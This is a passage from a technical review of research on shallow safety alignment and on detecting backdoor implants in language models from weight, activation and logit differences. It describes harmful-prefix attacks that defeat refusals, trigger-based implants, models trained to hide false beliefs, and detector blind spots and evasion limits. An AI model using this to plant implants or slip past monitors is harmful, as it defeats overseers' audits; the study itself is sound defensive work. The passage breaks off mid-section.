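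Qi, Panda and colleagues similarly point out that, in real training, people who write SFT examples don't write a harmful opening followed by a refusal. In RL, a model that has learned to open with refusals rarely samples a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for what it would write next. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, add that the KL divergence penalties in developers' training discourage changes to most of the answer. They also found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B began every refusal to 50 harmful requests with "I", and 96% of them with "I cannot fulfill".

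*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why SFT and DPO mostly change the start of a refusal. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already assigns high probability to the remaining tokens, so they contribute little to the gradient. In SFT, the gradient on the correct token's raw score is its probability minus one. If a refusal's first token has probability 0.02 and a later token has probability 0.99, their gradients are −0.98 and −0.01.

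But the theorem assumes that the later probabilities are close to 1. In the two Llama models the group measured, they rose sharply after the opening but settled nearer 0.5, which would still leave a push of 0.5. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a softer version of their assumption. The theorem also covers only the start of training, so it explains a tendency towards early tokens better than it explains an abrupt stop.

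The same decay appears in diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over many steps and in varying order rather than from left to right. *A2D* (2025) measured per-token KL divergence in these models and found that it was high in the early steps and collapsed later, whatever the order. This suggests that the decay depends more on what the model settles early than on position in the text.

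### Training that reaches further into the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adds safety recovery examples to the training data, in which a harmful request is followed by the beginning of a harmful answer and then by a refusal. The harmful part is up to 100 tokens long, and half of the examples omit it. The group fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with ordinary instructions and the original model's answers to them, to keep its other behaviour stable. KL divergence on the later tokens of harmful answers rose substantially. When an answer had already begun harmfully, the model continued it in 2.8% to 4.5% of cases, compared with 42% to 57% before. Its win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

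This remedy is ordinary SFT, so the changes SFT makes are not inherently shallow. The depth of the change depended on which token positions the training examples covered.

The second remedy protects the first tokens during later fine-tuning. It replaces the usual SFT loss with

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

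where π<sub>aligned</sub> is the model before fine-tuning and β<sub>t</sub> sets how firmly the loss holds position t in place. The gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token's probability rises above its original value. If that probability has grown by a factor of e² (about 7.4), the weight is 0.04 for β = 2 and 0.90 for β = 0.1. The researchers used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones, so fine-tuning could change the body of an answer much more freely than its opening.

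After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time with the standard loss and 4.6% with the protective one. The protective loss usually lowered performance on ordinary tasks only slightly. The summarisation score fell from 51.7 to 50.1, though accuracy on school maths fell more, from 41.7% to 37.4%.

Two methods from 2026 also report deeper changes:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer is under the safety-trained model than under the untrained one. Its staged training raised the average difference in log-probability at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. At 3.3, the safety-trained model gives the unsafe token about 1/27 of its former probability, and at 9.0 about 1/8,000.
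- *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models for safety with verifiable rewards. KL divergence stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts and very low on general ones.

The first result also shows that the baseline was not entirely shallow, since a factor of 27 at positions 20 to 100 is a substantial change.

### Newer models and later decision points

Models from 2025 still behave as if their safety training were shallow. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models the start of a harmful answer and measured how often they refused to continue it. After 25 harmful tokens, refusal rates in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, which the group regards as deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Recovery training raised Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate after 500 harmful tokens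 from 1.3% or less to between 47% and 61%. But the model still refused less often as the harmful opening grew longer, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper alignment only moves the point of failure later.

This test counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase within the next 50 tokens, so it may have missed refusals that were worded differently. It also measured behaviour rather than KL divergence, which only the developer can compute for a closed model such as Claude. None of these studies tests the leading models of 2026, so it is not known whether those are still shallow.

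A model's activations can show that an answer is harmful long after the model has stopped resisting. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn in the middle of an answer and read the model's activations there. A simple linear classifier distinguished harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5% accuracy, and did much better than one that read the latest ordinary token. Inserting the marker also led many models to stop and refuse. The shallowness of safety training therefore affects a model's behaviour late in an answer more than an investigator's ability to detect harm there.

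In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a short stretch of text determines the rest of the answer, and make that stretch explicit. Their model first assesses the user's intent, then writes a decision to comply or refuse, and only then replies. They trained it with GRPO. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the decision was correct and a reply followed. In multi-turn tests, this version raised the share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

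To isolate the effect of RL, the group compared the trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions. KL divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The plot is less direct evidence than it looks, because it uses the base model's ordinary answer, which contains no assessment or decision, and the group marked the decision's position from separate answers.

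Their experiments on the decision itself are better evidence. Writing "refuse" into the decision line made even the untrained model safe, and removing the line from training did more damage than any other change they tested. RL also had some effect beyond the decision, but when the reply following the decision had already begun harmfully, protection faded gradually in Llama and almost disappeared in Qwen3.

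### Depth after SFT, preference training and RL

Most safety-trained models were trained with several methods, so studies of them can't show which method produced the shallow change. Lyu and colleagues' theory predicts the same shallow concentration for SFT and DPO. The most detailed comparison of RL and SFT comes from maths.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5 32B with versions trained on problems whose answers a program can check. No safety behaviour was trained. Using the models' own answers to competition maths questions, the researchers computed the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence at each token, which averages the KL divergence of each model's distribution from the midpoint between the two. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate the average across tokens.

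In one RL model, more than 83% of tokens had almost no divergence. In the other, which was trained with stricter limits on each update, the figure was over 98%. Average divergence was highest near the start of the answer, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its result and stops. In individual answers, high divergence occurred throughout.

SFT also produced a peak near the start, but its divergence was higher across the whole answer, and many more tokens changed substantially. An early peak therefore doesn't indicate safety training or distinguish RL from SFT. RL differs from SFT in leaving the rest of the answer mostly unchanged.

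RL's gain in accuracy depends on the few tokens it changes. When Meng and colleagues had the base model write an answer but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the RL model's choices, they progressively recovered the gain. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the RL model's answers removed it. Even at the tokens that changed most, RL usually shifted probability among candidates the base model already favoured.

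Two features of the measurement limit the comparison with safety studies. Meng and colleagues plotted position as a fraction of the answer's length, so the first five tokens of a 5,000-token solution take up only 0.1% of the scale. They also took the measurements on text written by each fine-tuned model, so the SFT and RL plots come from different answers.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the UniReason 14B models, names Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting point of its controlled experiment. This supports the earlier suspicion that the comparison of these models' weights used the wrong checkpoint.

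The RL version's KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 on maths and 0.019 on instruction following, compared with 0.372 and 0.283 for an SFT version trained on a larger model's answers to the same questions. The RL model also improved more, averaging 53.8 on four maths tests, while the SFT model averaged 32.3 and the base model 27.7. Its smaller drift therefore can't be a result of learning less.

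A second SFT version, trained on long reasoning traces, came closer to RL with an average of 49.8. Huan and colleagues also looked at how the base model would have ranked each token that a trained model chose. The ranks differed at only a few positions in RL answers but throughout SFT answers. For one maths question, 15 tokens changed rank after RL and 390 after SFT. These are raw counts, and a longer answer has more tokens that can differ.

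No study here clearly matches SFT and RL on task performance and then compares drift token by token. That comparison would require several SFT and RL models with equal scores, tested on the same text. It would also have to separate the effect of position from that of vocabulary, because answers tend to open with the same few words. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two by taking a word's average KL and subtracting the average KL at the positions where the word occurs. If "Wait" averages 0.5 nats and its positions average 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is attributed to the word.

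Until someone runs that comparison, the evidence supports only the conclusion that RL on checkable tasks concentrates its changes in fewer tokens than SFT does, and that both methods can produce shallow or deep changes, depending on what the examples or rewards cover.

### Where an implant's drift would sit

Safety training is often shallow, mainly changing the first few tokens of an answer, because a refusal usually begins there. An implant in the same model takes effect wherever the model makes the choice the implant is meant to influence. If a coding assistant inserts a flaw only when it writes a login function, the change may begin hundreds of tokens into the answer. An assistant that favours one seller may show no change until it names a product.

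Qi, Panda and colleagues ran the one implant experiment that bears on token position. They used SFT to make models refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. With the standard loss, the trigger produced harmful answers 90.9% of the time in Llama and 82.3% in Gemma. With a loss that protects the first five tokens of the answer, the rates were 10.9% and 1.9%. This implant therefore depended heavily on the opening tokens, but its purpose was to cancel a refusal, which also occurs there. The experiment didn't test implants that act later in an answer and didn't use RL.

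Even a per-position average can mislead for implants that act later in the answer. If the 5-token burst of 2 nats in the model from the start of this section moved to a random place in each answer, it would be present at any given position in about 1% of answers, and the average there would again be about 0.03 nats. The plot would be almost flat, like that of a model with a small drift everywhere. The largest value in each answer would still be about 2 nats, so an auditor should examine the peaks in individual answers before averaging.

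If the auditor's only earlier checkpoint is the pretrained model, ordinary safety training and chat formatting will produce large differences at the start of many answers, which can mask an implant that also acts there. Finding that safety training mostly changes an answer's first few tokens doesn't show how well a detector will work if it reads activations on the first tokens of ordinary text, because that detector doesn't use the model's answers.

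## Detecting hidden behaviour from weight differences

An auditor who has the checkpoints from before and after training can subtract one from the other and search the difference for signs of an implant. Most of the methods published in 2025 and 2026 analyse whole matrices, so an implant's strength relative to the rest of the update matters more than the absolute size of either. The third step of the argument, that a smaller difference makes the search harder, would be right if auditors instead examined weights one at a time.

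### A weak change that stands out

Suppose that further training moves every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix up or down at random by about 0.00001, and that an implant adds a rank-one change whose only non-zero singular value is 0.01. If the implant's change spreads evenly over the matrix, it moves each entry by 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024, a quarter of the random movement. Counting changed weights would not reveal the implant, because every weight changes with or without it.

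The singular values are far more revealing. Random movements mostly cancel along any one direction. Random matrix theory gives the largest singular value that noise of typical size σ produces in an m by n matrix:

$$\sigma(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n}) = 0.00001 \times (64 + 64) \approx 0.0013$$

The implant's 0.01 is almost eight times larger. The implant contributes under 6% of the squared size of the weight difference, yet the strongest direction of that difference is within about four degrees of the implant's direction.

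Dividing both changes by ten doesn't affect this ratio, so a small update is no harder to search than a large one if the weights are stored exactly. If RL's ordinary changes are smaller than SFT's, an implant of a given strength would stand out more. The implant becomes hard to find only when it is weak relative to everything else. In this example, it can't be distinguished from the noise below a strength of about 0.0006.

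Rounding to bfloat16 hides many small weight changes. If the base checkpoint is already in bfloat16 and its weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, a change of 0.00001 survives rounding only in weights smaller than about 0.004 in magnitude, which are some 15% of the total. The other 85% look unchanged, which is typical of an RL model, and this share is again practically the same with or without the implant.

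If we treat the surviving entries as a random 15% sample, the implant's strength falls to 15% of its former value, or 0.0015. The noise falls only with the square root of 15%, to about 0.0005, so the implant is three times as strong as the noise, down from eight times. If only 1% of the changes survived, the implant and the noise would be about equally strong, and the auditor could easily miss the implant. But a model running on those rounded weights would also have lost 99% of the implant's strength.

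An implanted behaviour is harder to detect among real weight changes than among random noise, because legitimate training, whether SFT or RL, also produces strong directions. An auditor who ranks the directions by strength may find the implant's well down the list.

### Why a trigger leaves a concentrated change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, give a simple reason to expect low rank. Suppose that training repeatedly adjusts a matrix M on one fixed input v. The gradient at each step is a column vector g, which depends on the loss, multiplied by the row vector vᵀ. After T steps with learning rate η, the total change is

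$$M_T - M_0 = -\eta \left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\right) v^{\top}$$

Weight updates that share one input direction sum to a matrix of rank one, however many steps there are. A trigger phrase probably produces similar activations every time it appears, so the updates it causes would have similar input directions and add up. Ordinary training data produces varied activations, so its updates spread over many directions.

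This derivation also applies to RL, because the advantage that multiplies each gradient changes the size and sign of g but not v. The derivation is idealised, though, because a real layer's inputs shift as the earlier layers change.

### The singular-vector monitor

Zhong and Raghunathan built a detector on this idea. It needs the two checkpoints and some ordinary conversations, but no fine-tuning data or examples of the trigger.

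1. **Subtract.** Each layer has two matrices that write results into the activations passed to the next layer, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block. The auditor subtracts the base version of each from the trained version.
2. **Decompose.** The auditor takes the SVD of each difference and keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, which gives 40 directions per layer.
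3. **Calibrate.** The trained model processes ordinary conversations. For every token, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the layer's activations and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values.
4. **Flag.** The monitor flags a new input if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

The size of the weight change has no effect after the second step. Singular values determine which directions are selected, but the cosine similarities depend only on direction.

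Calibration also limits false alarms. If a conversation resembles the n − 1 conversations seen before it, the chance that it falls beyond a given end of a given range is 1/n. Each of the t directions has a range with two ends, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model with the last three layers left out, as in the experiments, t is 1,160. With 45,000 calibration conversations, the bound is about 5%. The measured rates were much lower, at 0.2% to 0.7%, probably because one odd conversation falls outside many ranges at once.

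The monitor also widens its range after each alarm, so it may not raise another when the same trigger reappears. Someone therefore has to act on the first alarm.

### Results by training method

Every implant in the main test made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Zhong and Raghunathan took the LoRA and PPO models from other groups and trained the fully fine-tuned ones themselves. The PPO models come from a 2024 competition, where the human feedback was poisoned so that training rewarded harmful answers to prompts containing the trigger.

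| Training | Trigger | Models | Triggered prompts flagged | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one word | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| | several words together | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| | any of several words | 1 | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| | a date | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| | mention of a company | 1 | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
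| Full fine-tuning | one word | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| | two words together | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| | either of two words | 15 | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| PPO | one phrase | 5 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's headline claim of 93% to 100% excludes one LoRA model, for which the monitor flagged only 27% of triggered prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that its trigger words were too common in the calibration conversations, so the monitor had learned to treat them as normal. When they trained a replacement with rarer trigger words, detection rose to only 53% of prompts and 70% of completions, so common words can be only part of the explanation.

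The 93% detection rate for full fine-tuning understates how well the monitor detects mature implants. The 45 models are checkpoints saved every 100 steps from nine training runs, and the implants matured at around step 250. The monitor missed some triggered prompts at steps 100 and 200, but flagged every one from step 300 onwards in all nine runs.

These figures also depended on how well the researchers had made the implants. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on a small and uneven dataset, produced incoherent text, and the monitor flagged only 38% to 82% of triggered prompts. The PPO models show no sign of being harder than the others, but there are two reasons not to read the table as a comparison of RL with SFT:

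- The weight differences for the PPO models run from the pretrained Llama 2 7B, while those for the LoRA and fully fine-tuned models run from its chat version. The PPO differences therefore include any SFT that came before.
- Most of the figures are at or near 100%, so the test is too easy to show which kind of implant is harder to find. That would take weaker implants, matched for strength and installed by each method.

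The monitor was less consistent on three models trained to forget a subject, flagging 91%, 36% and 95% of their answers to questions about that subject.

### Size against direction on the PPO models

Zhong and Raghunathan compared their monitor with two other detectors on the five PPO models. One measures how far the activations of the trained model are from those of the base model on the same prompt, and flags the largest distances. The other, BEAT, uses only outputs. It relies on the fact that a trigger of this kind is universal, so adding triggered text to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that each detector flagged, and the percentages in the headings are the false-alarm rates:

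| PPO model | Monitor (under 2%) | Monitor without the base checkpoint (10%) | Activation distance (2%) | BEAT (2%) | BEAT (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% | 11.5% | 32.0% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% | 51.8% | 2.9% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 19.8% | 8.0% | 43.5% |

Activation distance failed because it measures only the size of the change in activations. These models had also learned to refuse harmful requests, and this legitimate training changed their activations greatly. Harmful requests with no trigger set off the detector 39% to 85% of the time, and in three of the five models it flagged them more often than triggered ones. The monitor avoids this problem because the changes from safety training and from the implant mostly lie in different directions. In one PPO model, the twelfth-strongest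 direction of a single matrix in an early layer was enough to separate prompts with the trigger from those without.

BEAT scored low partly because the test was demanding. Its developers had measured false alarms on 100 short prompts, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan used a wide mix of real conversations. Many of these contain instructions, such as a request to summarise the text above, that also stop a model from refusing.

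The second column shows how well the monitor works without the base checkpoint. Zhong and Raghunathan took singular vectors from the trained weights instead of from the weight difference. The monitor worked on two models but did no better than chance on two others, even at a 10% false-alarm rate.

### Monitoring and auditing before release

The monitor catches a trigger when somebody uses it, but an auditor examining a model before release doesn't know the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method can't reveal an implant if no calibration conversation contains it. An implant with no trigger would affect the calibration conversations too, so the monitor would treat it as normal.

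An auditor can still read the conversations that score highest or lowest on each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for three ordinary instruction-tuned models, scoring a million conversations and having a language model summarise the extremes. They found 26 directions related to emoji in Qwen 2.5 7B and one or two in each of the others. When they gave the models 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But the method missed some things, including politics, which made up 3.7% of a sample of OLMo's SFT data.

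### Classifiers trained on many models

Another approach is to train a simple classifier on updates labelled as clean or poisoned. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained one for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), using 400 clean LoRA updates and 100 poisoned ones per family. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of the training data for each poisoned update. Each classifier used five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one late layer, and correctly classified all 100 unseen updates in its family.

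Single statistics did worse, and the group reported how well each one separated the two classes. The measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned update ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures are averages over the four matrices:

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the update (Frobenius norm) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
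| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Largest singular value as a share of the sum | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Evenness of the singular values (entropy) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Share of extreme entries (kurtosis) | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The size of the update was the weakest clue in all three families, and statistics describing its shape were much better. However, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norm statistics, which measure size, separated poisoned from clean updates perfectly in a set of Qwen 2.5 1.5B models. The two studies may differ in how closely the clean training runs matched the poisoned ones, which could affect the results because a longer run or a higher learning rate generally makes an update larger.

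Among implants of the same kind, those trained with a smaller share of poisoned data were harder to interpret, even though the classifier caught them all. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues listed the 20 tokens that the strongest direction of a poisoned Llama update favoured most, then checked where the word that the trigger was meant to produce ranked among them. They counted a missing word as rank 21. The word's average rank was 4.75 with 5% of the training data poisoned, 9.59 with 3%, and 20.35 with 1%, where it was nearly always missing from the list.

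None of these LoRA updates came from RL, and a classifier trained on SFT updates might mistake a clean RL update for a poisoned one. The poisoned updates stood out because their strength was concentrated in a few directions, but RL on harmless maths problems also concentrated the update in the matched LoRA runs that Liu and colleagues compared.

Signatures learned from one set of models also transfer poorly. The method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues requires a new labelled set for each model family. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) took a singular direction from the weight difference of one implanted model and used it to detect triggered prompts in models with other implants, with an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.63. Their implants came from SFT and direct weight editing, not RL. Zhong and Raghunathan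 avoid the problem by computing new directions from each suspect model.

Both kinds of detector have been tested mainly on implants whose makers weren't trying to evade detection, and Zhong and Raghunathan state that their detector is not robust against someone who tries to evade it.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

An auditor can't learn what an implant does from a flagged input or a verdict of "poisoned". In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter, a small LoRA update, that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how it has changed. They made 4,760 versions of the same model, each with a different hidden topic that appeared only after a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of them to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100.

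A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned model directly and 1.38 for guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did almost as well on versions with a kind of trigger it had not been trained on. It also worked on versions made with full fine-tuning, very well for Gemma 3 4B but noticeably less well for Qwen3-4B.

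An adapter trained to name hidden topics scored only 1.25, close to the lowest possible score, at summarising news stories that a model had learned. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, and these failed on all 100 test versions of each of five models. The researchers suggest that a model can produce a hidden behaviour more easily than it can work backwards to the input that sets it off. They leave open whether the adapter reads the weight change itself or the activations it causes. Their main experiments used no RL-trained models.

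*Introspection Adapters* (2026) applies a similar idea to AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of concerning behaviour that were trained not to confess when questioned. An automated investigator found more of the hidden behaviours with such an adapter than with any other tool tested. The models acquired their behaviours through several methods, but testing the argument about RL would require models that differ only in whether SFT or RL installed the behaviour.

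Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that on some of their seven implanted behaviours, these adapters missed the behaviour and consistently reported a wrong one. Their alternative gave a useful signal on all seven and roughly halved the rate of invented answers, but it also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor seldom has.

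### Recovering the training data

An auditor could also use the weights to approximate the training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the base and fine-tuned weights to search a large public collection for texts that would produce a similar model. On a news classification task, a model trained on the selected texts reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen texts and 88% for the expert benchmark. They tested the method on classification models and on models trained with SFT.

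*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data. It averages the base and fine-tuned weights in varying ratios to create substitutes for the intermediate checkpoints that developers don't release. The average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, two older and much smaller models. These estimates are too coarse to reveal an implant that accounts for 1% of the training data.

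Both methods assume that a fixed body of text produced the weight change, which isn't true of RL. Even a perfect reconstruction of the answers used in RL would mostly contain text the base checkpoint could have written, and the evidence of tampering would be in which answers received high scores. An auditor of an RL-trained model would therefore learn more from the reward model or scoring program, if the developer provides it, than from recovered text.

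## Detecting hidden behaviour from activations and outputs

Comparing activations or outputs, unlike comparing weights, requires the auditor to choose inputs for both models, usually without knowing the trigger. Training may have shifted the model slightly on ordinary text unrelated to the implant, and any collection of web pages can reveal that shift. Training has certainly changed the model on the inputs where the implant acts, but that change appears only on those inputs or ones close to them.

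### A constant shift on unrelated text

Averaging activation differences between the original and trained models over many texts reveals a small shift that is always present, but can miss a large one that is rare. Suppose training moves the activations by 0.1 units in one direction on every text, and the difference also varies randomly by about 2 units from text to text. Over 10,000 texts, the random part of the average shrinks to about 2/√10,000, or 0.02, so the shift of 0.1 is easy to detect. An implant that moves the activations by 50 units on only one text in 10,000 adds just 0.005 to the average, too little to distinguish from the noise.

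Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built a method on such constant shifts, which they call the activation difference lens. It works as follows:

1. Both models read the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. The auditor subtracts the base checkpoint's activations at the middle layer from the trained model's, and averages the result over the texts, separately for each of the five positions:

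$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{trained}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big)$$

2. The auditor translates each average into tokens. The simplest tool, the logit lens, applies the model's last output step to the average as if it came from the final layer. Another, Patchscope, inserts the average into a prompt whose pattern is to repeat words, and records which token the model predicts next.
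3. The auditor adds the average, scaled up, to the trained model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts. This is called steering. The scale is the largest at which the answers still make sense.

In one case, the researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. It recommended high-growth stocks.

The group tested 33 models, built from seven starting models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one, trained on lists of numbers, had learned to like cats. All were trained on fixed texts, not through RL. Depending on the kind of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training.

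To test whether this helps an auditor, the researchers gave GPT-5 the results and asked it to work out what each model had learned. GPT-5 could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. A second language model graded GPT-5's conclusions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant it had identified roughly the right subject and 4 or more meant it had identified specific details.

| What GPT-5 had | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
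|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

### Why the shift arises, and when it fades

If all the training documents are about a false cake recipe, a model that is always biased towards cake predicts them better. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing only the component of the trained model's activations along the averaged direction with the base checkpoint's. The loss on the training documents rose in all three models. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in two of them, so the bias had been making their predictions worse there. In the third, a small Gemma model, it rose slightly, but about as much as when they replaced the component along unrelated directions.

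If the shift comes from narrow data, broader data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding up to 80,000 ordinary web texts to the 40,000 false-fact documents in the training set. Even one web text for every ten documents made the traces much fainter. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5's average grade was never above 2. The added texts also made the smallest Llama model learn the false facts less well, but they affected the other two models' learning much less. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

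The 91% success rate therefore applies to models whose last training stage focused on one thing. An implant that makes up 1% of a large SFT dataset would look more like the mixed case. When the researchers used the pretrained model as the earlier checkpoint instead of the chat model, GPT-5 did about as well, even though the difference between the checkpoints then included all the chat training. They take this as a sign that narrow training leaves unrealistically strong traces, so the result is less reassuring than it seems.

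### Counting the tokens that training favours

An auditor can skip the activations and compare the models' next-token scores. These scores, called logits, are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute the change in the logit of every token v after a text x:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{trained}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

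The auditor runs the models from before and after training on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each position, the auditor lists the 100 tokens whose logits training raised most, then ranks all tokens by how many of these lists they appear in. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, any given token would appear in about 0.1% of the lists by chance. The method needs the full logits from both models but not their weights, so someone who can only read the models' answers can't use it.

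Kocher and colleagues compared this with the activation difference lens on a small Qwen model trained on false cake facts. At every mixture, from no web text to two web texts per document, their method found more relevant tokens and helped GPT-5 write a better description. Minder and Dumas worked on both papers, so the older method was presumably tested fairly. The researchers attribute the improvement to counting, which can detect a token that training consistently made more likely but that is still very unlikely to appear in an answer, whereas steering needs a strong signal.

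The harder test was a 70-billion-weight Llama model that other researchers had taught 52 false beliefs about reward models, then trained to hide them. One pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. Different reference texts brought out others:

| Text both models read | Token | Share of lists | Related hidden belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | "Kotlin" | 14.9% | Reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code |
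| Web text | "chocolate" | 12.5% | Reward models prefer recipes that include chocolate |
| Web text | "atomic" | 11.5% | Reward models like to see the atomic numbers of elements |
| Multilingual text | "color" | 16.8% | Reward models prefer Spanish answers with a colour word |
| School maths problems | "odds" | 14.5% | A belief about writing probabilities as odds |

The researchers matched tokens to a list of beliefs they had beforehand. They counted "Tech" and "math" as matches, but an auditor without the list could hardly guess the beliefs from those tokens. "Kotlin" is a much better lead, though it only suggests where to look. The last two rows show that some traces are stronger on text that resembles the situations where the belief applies.

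A finished model has usually been trained on several objectives, so the tokens may come out mixed together. Kocher and colleagues tried to separate them by grouping tokens that rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false cake facts and false claims about code comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained programming words and one stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

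The token ranking does not distinguish an implanted behaviour from the effects of legitimate training. For a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, for example, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps".

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Both methods need an earlier checkpoint, and both look for traces on ordinary text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, treat drift on ordinary text as a nuisance and remove it. They start from a public model that they assume is clean, which needn't be the suspect's own base checkpoint, and train it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts:

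$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x_i) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

Here l runs over the layers, and the activations are those at the last token of the prompt. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing, but training does not push it to learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ, in distance or angle.

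The method is useful largely because the difference extends beyond the exact trigger to related prompts. One test model answered with a quotation from Voldemort, but only when the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Neutral prompts about Harry Potter and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series didn't trigger the behaviour. Both groups still scored among the top 5%, so an auditor reading the list from the top would have had two good clues.

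### Scores for SFT, poisoned preferences and RL

For the evaluation, Haselhorst and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts, without telling it about any hidden behaviour. They used the same groups for every suspect. Claude then rated how closely each group related to each suspect's hidden behaviour.

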